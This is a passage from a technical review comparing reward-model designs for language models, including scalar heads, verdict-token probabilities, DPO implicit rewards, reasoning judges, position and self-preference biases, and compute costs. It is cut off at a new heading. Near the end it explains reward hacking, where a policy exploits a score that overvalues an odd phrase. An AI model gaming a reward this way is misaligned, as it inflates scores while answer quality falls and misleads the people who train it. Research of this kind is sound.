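The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with d in place of the difference between two rewards. The second is a penalty that grows with the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that verdict models and scalar-head models train on the same kind of objective. I would add that d is computed from both responses together, so the formula matches Bradley-Terry without assuming that each response has its own score.

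Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so training keeps pushing the model to be more confident. With smoothing, the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε, or d = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. GRAM uses ε = 0.1, so the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.33 at 2.2 and 0.60 at 6, so a very confident correct verdict has almost as high a loss as a 50/50 verdict.

The best amount of smoothing depends on the test. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, accuracy peaked at 71.9% with ε = 0.01. On RewardBench, it peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1. For a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%, so most of GRAM's advantage there must come from something other than smoothing.

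### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the models on held-out pairs from that collection and on two benchmarks from other sources.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
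| Scalar head, with next-token training added | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Verdict tokens | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

On RewardBench, GRAM scored 11.0 points higher than the plain scalar head and 5.1 higher than the plain verdict-token model. Comparing the two plain models is a better test of verdict tokens themselves. The scalar head did better on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and the same happened with the 3-billion-parameter models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a scalar head overfits because it learns to map a response directly to a number, whereas a verdict model has a harder and more varied task.

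The second row complicates that explanation a little. Adding next-token training to the scalar head improved its scores on all three tests and gave it the best score of all on familiar data. Some of the advantage of verdict tokens may therefore come from preserving the model's language abilities during training.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results for GRAM in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*. GRAM sometimes beat a plain scalar head on helpfulness and harmlessness, but it was consistently worse on instruction following and mathematics. The researchers trained and tested separately on each type of task, so their setup is closer to the first column of the table than to the other two. Their results show that GRAM's lead on familiar data isn't general, but they don't contradict the finding about unfamiliar data.

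### Reasoning before the verdict

A scalar head has to produce its number straight away. A model that outputs words can first write out an assessment of the answer, which I'll call z, and then give its verdict:

r(x, y, z) = P("Yes" | x, y, z, instruction).

The model samples its assessment z at random, so the same answer can get a different score each time. Suppose a solution contains an error that the assessment identifies half the time. The probability of "Yes" is 0.02 when the error is identified and 0.98 when it isn't. A correct solution always gets 0.90. With one assessment per solution, the wrong solution scores higher half the time, although its average score is only 0.50. If we average the scores from four assessments, it scores higher only when all four miss the error, which happens about 6% of the time.

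Zhang and colleagues average the verdict's probability over 32 assessments. In one example, a word problem involves two streaming services that cost $10 each, but the solution counts $10 for both together. Their discriminative baseline scored this solution 0.999, while the average after reasoning was 0.0015. For a harder problem whose solution contained an arithmetic slip, the average was 0.438, so a fair number of the assessments probably missed the slip. A 9-billion-parameter model used the method to choose among another model's solutions to grade-school problems, which raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%.

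Good reasoning is harder to train than good verdicts because preference data rarely include reasoning. Mahan and colleagues therefore had the model generate several assessments of each pair of answers, then used DPO to favour those that led to the verdict people had given. On data similar to its training data, the trained model matched a scalar head's accuracy of about 74%. On RewardBench it reached 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for verdict tokens without reasoning. Fine-tuning on the successful assessments instead of using DPO barely improved on the untrained model.

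Mahan and colleagues also tried giving a model the correct verdict and having it write a matching assessment. Training on these assessments worked well on familiar data, but on RewardBench the model did worse than before training. They suspect that the assessments were too unlike what the trained model would have written.

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to GRAM, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It first trains a separate 14-billion-parameter model, on about 40,000 comparisons with explanations written by people, to justify a given verdict on two answers. This justification model then writes justifications for a million labelled comparisons that had none, and the reward model learns from them to write a justification and then a verdict. Training then continues for three rounds, each with 500,000 unlabelled pairs. In each round, the reward model supplies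 the verdicts, the justification model justifies them, and the reward model trains on the result.

To choose among several justifications, they use a score that resembles pointwise mutual information but divides the two log-probabilities instead of subtracting one from the other:

−log P(justification | answers and verdict) / log P(justification).

The score is never above zero, and higher is better. A generic justification with a log-probability of −60 in context and −80 without it gets −0.75. A specific justification with −90 in context and −200 without it gets −0.45, so it scores higher even though it is less probable in context.

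The reward model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 85.7% on RM-Bench. With the same labelled data, a model using plain verdict tokens reached 79.2% and one with a scalar head reached 76.0%. Majority voting over 16 runs added only 0.4 points. The result is strong, but it doesn't isolate the value of reasoning, because the two simpler models didn't have the unlabelled pairs or help from a larger model.

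Feng and colleagues isolate it better. Their model writes a critique of one response, and a second turn then asks "Is this response good?" The reward is the probability of "Yes". During training, they average it over four critiques per response and treat the averages for the chosen and rejected responses as Bradley-Terry strengths. These are the accuracies with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

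| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar head | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalar head, with critiques from the untrained model in its input | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| "Yes" after a critique, both trained | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

The untrained model's critiques added almost nothing. Training the critiques and verdicts together helped most in mathematics, where checking a step can settle the question. The training method also mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.7% in mathematics when rewarded only for correct verdicts between two responses, and 85.4% when trained with the researchers' own method.

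### When the probability is nearly 0 or 1

Once an assessment ends with "Response B is better", the verdict "B" is almost certain, so its probability mostly measures whether the verdict matches the assessment. The model's remaining uncertainty is in which assessment it happens to write, and a single run doesn't show that.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much reasoning sharpens the probabilities of a verdict. When GPT-4o chose between two answers in RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, so after reasoning the probabilities contain hardly more information than the verdict word itself.

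Reasoning can therefore lower accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B rated answers one at a time, its average ratings ranked 79.3% of RewardBench pairs correctly without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Reasoning helped when models chose directly between two answers. In that format, Mahan and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of an untrained model of the same type from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench, and Wang, Zhang and Choi also found an improvement for Llama, from 68.6% to 74.2%. A small model may need to write out its reasoning to compare two long texts, whereas rating a single text is easier and the spread of the model's ratings is worth keeping.

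*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's graded confidence as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Reward Auditor* tests for drops in confidence when someone rewords the input, because confidence can drop before any verdict changes.

Reporting log-odds instead of probabilities preserves some of the lost detail. Log-odds of 8 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999, which look the same in most reports and may round to the same number in low-precision arithmetic. The difference of 4 in log-odds may not be meaningful, however, because training without label smoothing keeps increasing the gaps on pairs the model already gets right.

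### The order of the answers

Pairwise verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. Suppose the model gives "A", the label for the first answer, a probability of 0.8 when answer 1 is first and 0.6 when answer 2 is first. If we used only the most probable word, the verdict would be "A" both times, so each answer would win once and they would tie. Averaging the probabilities breaks the tie in favor of answer 1, which gets 0.8 in the first order and 0.4 in the second, for an average of 0.6.

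GRAM uses this average as its reward:

r(x, y) = ½ [P("A" | y first, other answer second) + P("B" | other answer first, y second)].

The score therefore always requires a second answer. For a preference pair, that is the other answer in the pair. For a longer list, Wang and colleagues pick one candidate at random and compare all the others with it, so the scores depend somewhat on which candidate they pick.

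Averaging the probabilities from the two orders corrects the ranking better than it corrects the margin. Suppose that appearing first adds a constant b to an answer's log-odds, and that answer 1's real lead is d. The log-odds for answer 1 are d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so their average is d. With d = 0.5 and b = 5, the probabilities are 0.996 and 0.011, which average 0.503. Answer 1 still wins, but its lead has almost disappeared. Averaging the log-odds would preserve the lead if the bias is constant, but it may well not be. For instance, it might grow when the answers are long.

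Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers during training. This stops the model from learning that one position wins more often, but it doesn't guarantee that the model treats the positions equally. Judging each answer in its own context avoids the problem altogether, but the model can then no longer compare the answers' details.

### Judges favour text they find likely

The formula for a verdict doesn't include the answer's likelihood, but that likelihood can still influence the verdict. Wataoka and colleagues came to this through a related problem, the tendency of models to prefer their own answers. They used human votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's.

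They suspected that the judge was reacting to familiarity. For six open models, they computed each answer's perplexity, which is low when the length-normalised log-likelihood is high. Most of the models favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference. Later Llama models showed the same tendency. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but its perplexities weren't available, so the explanation hasn't been tested on the model that prompted it.

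The effect also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), answers from a judge's own model family averaged a log-probability of −0.69 per token under the judge (a perplexity of about 2), and answers from other families averaged −1.38 (a perplexity of about 4). Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%.

Some of this preference may reflect quality rather than bias. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and better, and a strong model may prefer its own answers partly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate high-quality judgements of the same answers, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues use a comparison with human votes for a similar purpose. *Who Judges Matters* leaves open whether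 likelihood causes the preference at all.

Likelihood doesn't fully explain self-preference, either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each judge. Self-preference persisted, with a ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. Because the medical ratio is so close to 1, familiarity could account for most of the effect in medicine and much less of it in coding.

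In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a multilingual judge correct and incorrect answers to exam questions in different languages. The log-odds of the judge's verdict had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers, so perplexity differences account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the log-odds. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones with the same perplexity.

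## Likelihood scores compared with scalar heads

Published reward models usually differ in their training data and starting points as well as in how they compute a score, so ranking them doesn't show which kind of score is better. A fairer comparison trains the same language model on the same preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and changes only the reward formula. In one version, a new scalar head computes the reward ⟨u, h⟩ from h, the hidden representation of the prompt and answer. The other version uses the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the trained model and its reference model. Both versions can fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so the interesting differences are in how they rank answers in new pairs.

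### Early results on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared likelihood scores with scalar heads using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five datasets from other sources.

On familiar data the two scores were about equally accurate, with the scalar head ahead in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data the scalar head was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. For example, when Gemma-2B was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scalar head and the implicit reward both reached 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the scalar head averaged 64.1% and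 the implicit reward 59.7%. With Gemma-7B, the implicit reward did better on familiar pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but worse on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

Two other tests changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a different language model wrote the answers. The scalar head did better than the likelihood scores in both tests.

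The scalar head also outperformed the implicit reward in chatbot training. In iterative DPO, a model writes several answers to each prompt, then trains on the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. Gemma-2B initially won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4. After two rounds, it won 13.9% when trained on pairs chosen using a scalar head and 11.1% when trained on pairs chosen using the implicit reward.

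There were exceptions when Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward did slightly better than the scalar head on two of the five unfamiliar datasets, and it scored 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with the scalar head's 56.3%. The training schedules also differed, because each method used the settings that had worked best for it on familiar data. The scalar heads went through the data once, while the DPO models went through it twice at one fifth of the learning rate.

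### Does judging require learning to write?

One popular explanation for the gap is that a scalar head only has to learn to check answers, while a model with an implicit reward seems to have to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. This is because the model has to make an answer more probable relative to the reference model to give it a higher reward. Writing a proof, for example, is usually harder than checking one.

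Razin and colleagues proved that this reasoning is wrong. Start with the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer is now exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the new model ranks them all properly. But its chance of writing a correct answer has barely improved in absolute terms if it was tiny before:

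P(correct answer) ≤ P_ref(correct answer) × e^(δ/β).

With β = 0.1 and a margin of δ = 0.3, the factor is about 20. A reference model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts becomes a model that solves it at most 20 times in a billion, yet its implicit reward separates right from wrong perfectly. (With β = 0.01, the same margin would allow a factor of about 10¹³, and the bound would be useless. Accuracy doesn't require any particular margin, though, so a smaller δ keeps the argument alive.)

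The theorem shows only that such a model exists. To test whether training finds one, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, but finding a valid one can be very hard. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route, and tested it on 200 more.

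The implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of the test pairs, and the scalar head did so in 98.0%. The model behind the implicit reward then generated one route for each network, including those from training, and none of the routes were valid.

This result concerns ranking accuracy, so the difference between checking answers and writing them may still help explain why DPO often produces worse chatbots than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

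### How one training step changes another answer's reward

Razin and colleagues propose that the real cause is which tokens an answer contains. They work out how one small training step on a prompt x, with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, changes the reward of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the network producing the hidden representations stays fixed, so the step changes only the list u in the scalar head, or only the unembedding matrix behind the implicit reward.

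For the scalar head, the change in reward is

η g × ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)) is large when the model currently ranks the training pair wrongly. The new answer gains reward if its hidden representation points more in the direction of the chosen response than of the rejected one. Its exact tokens matter only through that representation. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so a reworded version of a good answer should gain too. (This dependence on the starting model also gives scalar heads a way to inherit the value biases that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.)

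For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

η g β² × [S(y_w) − S(y_l)],

where S(v) is the sum, over every position k in the new answer and every position l in the training response v, of

ρ_kl × ⟨h(x′, y′ before token k), h(x, v before token l)⟩.

The inner product measures how similar the two contexts are. The weight ρ_kl depends on which tokens come next in them:

ρ_kl = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0)
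− P(the new answer's token in the training context)
− P(the training token in the new answer's context)
+ P(both contexts produce the same token, if we sample one from each).

If the two tokens are the same, the weight is never negative, and a similar context raises the reward much as it does for a scalar head. If they differ but each is likely in the other's context, as is normal for synonyms, the weight is usually negative. Training a model to prefer "yes" can therefore lower the reward of "sure" by moving probability from "sure" to "yes".

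For example, suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers, "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the training pair has "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. Two sampled answers match with probability 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. The weight between "sure" and "yes" is −0.3 − 0.3 + 0.26 = −0.34, and the weight between "sure" and "no" is −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.26 = −0.24, so the reward for "sure" changes by −0.34 − (−0.24) = −0.10.

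For the scalar head, suppose the hidden representations after the four answers are (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5), (−1.0, 0.1) and (−0.9, 0.4). The chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's is (2.0, 0.1). The table leaves out the constant factors in front of each formula.

| Answer | Role in training | Change with scalar head | Change with implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "yes" | Chosen | +2.02 | +0.90 |
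| "no" | Rejected | −1.99 | −1.10 |
| "sure" | Absent | +1.65 | −0.10 |
| "never" | Absent | −1.76 | −0.10 |

Both models have learned to score "yes" above "no". The scalar head now also scores "sure" above "never", while the implicit reward has lowered the scores of both words by the same amount, so they remain equal.

### Answers made of unseen tokens

The tie in the last two rows is an instance of a second theorem by Razin and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is one token long, each model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as training responses.

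Under these conditions both models fit the training set perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. This is because each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and the training loss never changes the rows of tokens that don't appear as responses. The difference between two such tokens' rewards therefore starts at zero and stays there.

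The scalar head has no such limit. With enough training, it correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the smallest-norm weight vector u that scores each chosen training response at least 1 higher than its rejected one. The scalar head generalises if the hidden representations place similar responses, such as "sure" and "yes", close together, but it may do no better than the implicit reward if they are poorly organised.

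Real answers rarely consist of one previously unseen token, and real training also updates the network. An earlier proof, which Razin and colleagues cite, showed that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same. So the theorem identifies a weakness but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

A controlled experiment without these assumptions suggests that it can be very large. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four small models, then tested them on the original phrases and on rewordings such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

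Scalar heads and implicit rewards both scored 100% on the original phrases, including with new prompts. On the reworded phrases, the scalar heads still scored 100%, while the implicit rewards scored about 2%.

An accuracy of 2% is much stranger than 50%, because it means the models preferred the disagreeing response almost every time. Word choice may explain part of this. Two of the four rejected phrases in training began with "My", and so did both of the reworded agreeing phrases. A model that learned to make "My" less probable as an opening would penalise agreement in the test. That would fit the proposed cause well, but it would also make the 2% figure specific to these phrases.

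### Rewording, translation and new subjects

The main experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests in which GPT-4 judged the answers. For the tests, they had GPT-4.1 reword the answers in held-out pairs or translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code.

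The table also includes verdict-token rewards, here the probability of "Yes". Each figure is an average over the six models and three training runs per model.

| Test pairs | Scalar head | Verdict token | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
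| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

Across the reworded and translated pairs, scalar heads averaged 66.5% and implicit rewards 60.2%. The scalar heads also did clearly better on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues suggest that held-out pairs from the same source are a mild case of rewording, since they resemble the training pairs in kind but use different words.

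On mathematics and code the order reversed, with implicit rewards averaging 72.0% and scalar heads 62.1%, so implicit rewards don't always generalise worse. The advantage comes entirely from the two RewardBench sets, because the scores tied on RewardMATH. The token-match formula doesn't explain the advantage. It explains why scalar heads would do better when only the wording changes, but not why either type would do better when the subject changes.

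Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, which contrast correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. All three kinds of reward reached 97% to 98% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench mathematics, which now differed from the training data mainly in wording, scalar heads scored 98.8%, verdict tokens 91.8% and implicit rewards 51.5%. On code, implicit rewards again did best, with 74.0% compared with 60.4% for scalar heads and 64.5% for verdict tokens. On the UltraFeedback pairs, scalar heads and implicit rewards did slightly worse than guessing.

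The implicit rewards scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics after training on general requests but only 51.5% after training on mathematics, which is odd. If the higher score reflected an ability to spot mathematical errors, training on such errors shouldn't have removed it. Both scores may depend on how the right and wrong solutions happen to be written. The scalar heads' 98.8% may too, since it is suspiciously high for such small models after 1,000 examples.

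Lin and colleagues found the opposite order from the table. When they trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the scalar head scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. They used about 100,000 training pairs, fifty times as many as the study in the table, and different training settings. The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects may therefore depend on the amount of data, but neither study tested this directly.

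### Why verdict tokens behave like scalar heads

In the table, verdict tokens mostly follow the scalar heads, even though they also come from the unembedding matrix and so might be expected to share the weakness of implicit rewards. They also followed the scalar heads in the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing phrases, where they ranked the reworded phrases perfectly.

The log-odds of a verdict have the same form as a scalar-head reward. Training on verdicts always compares "Yes" and "No", whereas training an implicit reward compares the tokens of the answers, which change from pair to pair. The important difference is therefore whether the model predicts the answer or conditions on it, not whether the reward is a probability.

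These results agree only partly with those from the experiments with GRAM. Scalar heads were 3.8 points better than verdict tokens on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and they were similarly ahead on familiar data in the GRAM experiments. But verdict tokens were ahead on unfamiliar data in those experiments, whereas here the two were level on average after training on general requests. Verdict tokens led on new subjects only after training on mathematics, by 56.3% to 50.5%.

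### Two other explanations

An implicit reward differs from a scalar head in two further ways that could have caused the gap. It uses the hidden representations at every position in the answer, whereas a scalar head normally uses only the last one. A representation from the middle of a sentence can be misleading, because the next word may be "not" and reverse the meaning. An implicit reward also subtracts the log-probability under the reference model.

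Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama-3.1-8B. They gave a scalar head the average of the hidden representations at all positions, and they trained an implicit reward without a reference model. The gap remained after each change, and also with other learning rates and values of β.

### Reward margins

Since reinforcement learning also uses the distance between rewards, Razin and colleagues measured the reward margin. This is the absolute difference between the rewards of the two answers in each pair, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards on the test set. Without this division, multiplying every reward by ten would make the margin ten times as large.

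| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A low margin means that relatively little of the variation in reward is between answers to the same prompt, and only that variation helps a model improve. Razin and colleagues had already proved that training can become very slow when a model's answers to a prompt all get nearly the same reward. Shifting probability from one answer to another then hardly changes the average reward, so the training algorithm gets only a weak signal.

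A confident mistake raises these margins as much as a confident success does. After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar heads had a margin of 1.09 on RewardBench mathematics, where their accuracy was 51.3%. A large margin there would speed up training in a more or less random direction. Verdict tokens don't reliably have the advantage. After training on mathematics, their average margin on new subjects was 0.25, less than half that of the implicit rewards.

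### Later comparisons

Newer evidence mostly supports the scalar head, although few studies match the training as closely. In the RMGAP benchmark, where the right answer depends on the style the prompt asks for, Zhou and Li included two versions of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters. The version with a scalar head ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO version's implicit reward. When picking the best of four answers, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The scalar head was better in all four subject areas. The two versions may have been trained on different preference data, so the readout might not be the only difference.

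*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which learning a reward takes fewer preference pairs than learning the same preferences through DPO. It reports a similar result from a small experiment on safety data, which compared DPO with a reward model made by replacing the output matrix of GPT-2 Large with a linear head. Razin and colleagues object that the theory relies on unusual formulas for the reward and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward.

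A scalar head can also be combined with written reasoning. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write an evaluation of several answers and then a score for each. They compared the written scores with those of a scalar head that used the hidden representation just before each written number, so the two methods differed only in how they got a number from the same context.

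Kendall's τ measures how well each ranking matched the true one, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The written scores reached 0.59. A scalar head without any reasoning reached 0.67, and a scalar head applied after reasoning, trained together with the model that wrote the reasoning, reached 0.71. Reasoning didn't help on safety questions, where the scalar head scored 0.93 without it and 0.85 with it.

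This doesn't show that a scalar head outperforms verdict probabilities, because a written score such as "7.5" leaves out the rest of the model's distribution over ratings.

### What each score costs

A forward pass is one run of a text through a model. The number of passes and the size of the model determine most of the compute needed to calculate a reward.

| Score | Forward passes to compare two answers | Models | Probabilities needed |
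| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar head | 2 | 1 | None |
| Likelihood of the answer | 2 | 1 | Every token in both answers |
| Implicit reward | 4 | 2 | Every token in both answers, from both models |
| Verdict on one answer at a time | 2 | 1 | The verdict words |
| Verdict on both answers, in both orders | 2, with both answers in each | 1 | The verdict words |
| Verdict after reasoning | As above, plus one short pass per written token | 1 | The verdict words |

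The implicit reward takes about twice as much compute as a scalar head of the same size, and both the trained model and the reference model have to be in memory unless they are loaded one at a time. For a fixed dataset, one can compute the reference model's log-likelihoods once and store them. That doesn't help during reinforcement learning, where every answer is new.

Computing a likelihood also requires applying the unembedding matrix at every position in the answer. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and hidden representations of 4,096 numbers, this matrix has about 524 million weights, while a scalar head has 4,096. In a model with 8 billion parameters, applying the matrix adds around 7% to the computation, which is minor compared with running a second model.

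If a developer has already made a chatbot with DPO and kept the reference model, the implicit reward needs no further training. But for training from scratch, Lin and colleagues report about 36 GPU hours for a scalar-head model with 7 billion parameters, and roughly twice that for DPO because it needs a second run through the data.

Written reasoning requires the most computation. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give its verdict either immediately, as "A" or "B", or after reasoning. An immediate verdict needs a single pass, like a scalar head, while the reasoning takes hundreds of tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 77.6% on three benchmarks with immediate verdicts and 84.2% with reasoning.

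They then used the probabilities to decide when reasoning was worthwhile. The model reasoned only if "A" and "B" had similar probabilities and other tokens also had unusually high ones. This used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning every time and reached 84.3%. A single scalar reward has no direct equivalent to the second check, because it doesn't include probabilities for other tokens.

### Access to probabilities and shared tokenizers

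Adding and training a scalar head requires access to the model's hidden representations, which in practice usually means having its weights. A likelihood score requires no training, but it does require the probability of every token in a text that someone else may have written. Companies that offer models over the internet don't always provide these probabilities, which is why the study of self-preference has no perplexities for GPT-4. Verdict tokens require the probabilities of only two words, and if those are unavailable, one can estimate them by sampling the verdict many times and counting the results.

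A further problem with ratios between unrelated models is that their tokenizers may differ. If one tokenizer keeps "Canberra" whole and another cuts it into three pieces, we can't subtract the models' log-likelihoods token by token, because the first model has one number where the second has three. Averages per token aren't comparable either. We can still subtract one model's total log-likelihood for the answer from the other's, because both totals refer to the same text. The usual implicit reward avoids this problem because a model and its own reference normally share a tokenizer.

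### Scores for parts of an answer

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so an implicit reward also seems to provide a score for each token. It even scores every token that could have come next, because each forward pass gives the whole next-token distribution. A scalar head can score a partial answer if applied at an earlier position, but comparing a thousand possible next tokens would require extending the text in a thousand ways.

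Ordinary training constrains only the total reward. Suppose a solution has three steps and a total reward of 3. The loss would be the same whether the steps had rewards of 1, 1 and 1 or 5, 0 and −2. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that this is why such scores are unreliable for finding the faulty step in a solution. They cite findings by Lin and Razin and their colleagues as a related warning, but don't think the log-ratio itself causes the problem.

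Their alternative keeps the ratio and changes the training. After t tokens, the score is

v_t = (β / t) × (sum of the first t log-ratios).

At every position, v_t is trained to predict whether the finished solution will be correct. The early part of a failed solution may be sound, but across many attempts, beginnings that often lead to correct answers should get higher scores. Each token is judged by how much it changes the running sum of log-ratios.

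On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in reasoning, this raised the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 39.1. Implicit rewards trained only on totals had scored 27.8 with DPO and 25.4 with correct-or-incorrect labels. Accuracy at choosing the best of several complete solutions rose much less, to 28.1% from 25.1% and 26.3%. We would expect this if training only on totals had left the totals roughly right and the individual steps poorly determined. The baselines are also implicit rewards, so the improvement doesn't show that a better-trained ratio would match a scalar head on reworded answers.

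## Training a model to raise a likelihood score

Reward accuracy measures how well a score ranks existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and shifts towards those that score highly. Suppose a score ranks normal answers almost perfectly but gives a very high value to any answer that contains one odd phrase. If no test answer contains the phrase, the accuracy figure won't reveal the problem. But once the model writes the phrase, training will make it increasingly common. The score then keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

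The size of the differences between scores matters too. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable. Suppose four answers, from best to worst, have rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02. Their advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. The order is right, but the update hardly distinguishes the best answer from the third best. Without the fourth answer, the other three would have advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a gap of 0.02 would have a large effect even if it were noise.

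### Rewarding a model with its own likelihood

The simplest likelihood reward is the log-probability of the answer under the starting model. With the usual penalty, the best possible model is π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z, as before. If r is log π_ref, then exp(r/β) is just π_ref to the power 1/β, so

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x).

The exponent is above 1 for every positive β. With β = 1 it is 2, so answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have weights of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these weights by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 11, and the first answer's new probability is about 0.9995.

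The order of the answers never changes, and the formula uses only the starting probabilities. Training therefore strengthens the model's existing preferences and adds no outside information. If the most likely answer is wrong, the model becomes even more likely to give it.

Many experiments compute the reward with the current model instead of the starting one, which makes the effect stronger. If β is above 1, the optimum is proportional to π_ref raised to the power β/(β − 1). If β is 1 or less, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answer that is most probable under π_ref.

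### When sharpening helps

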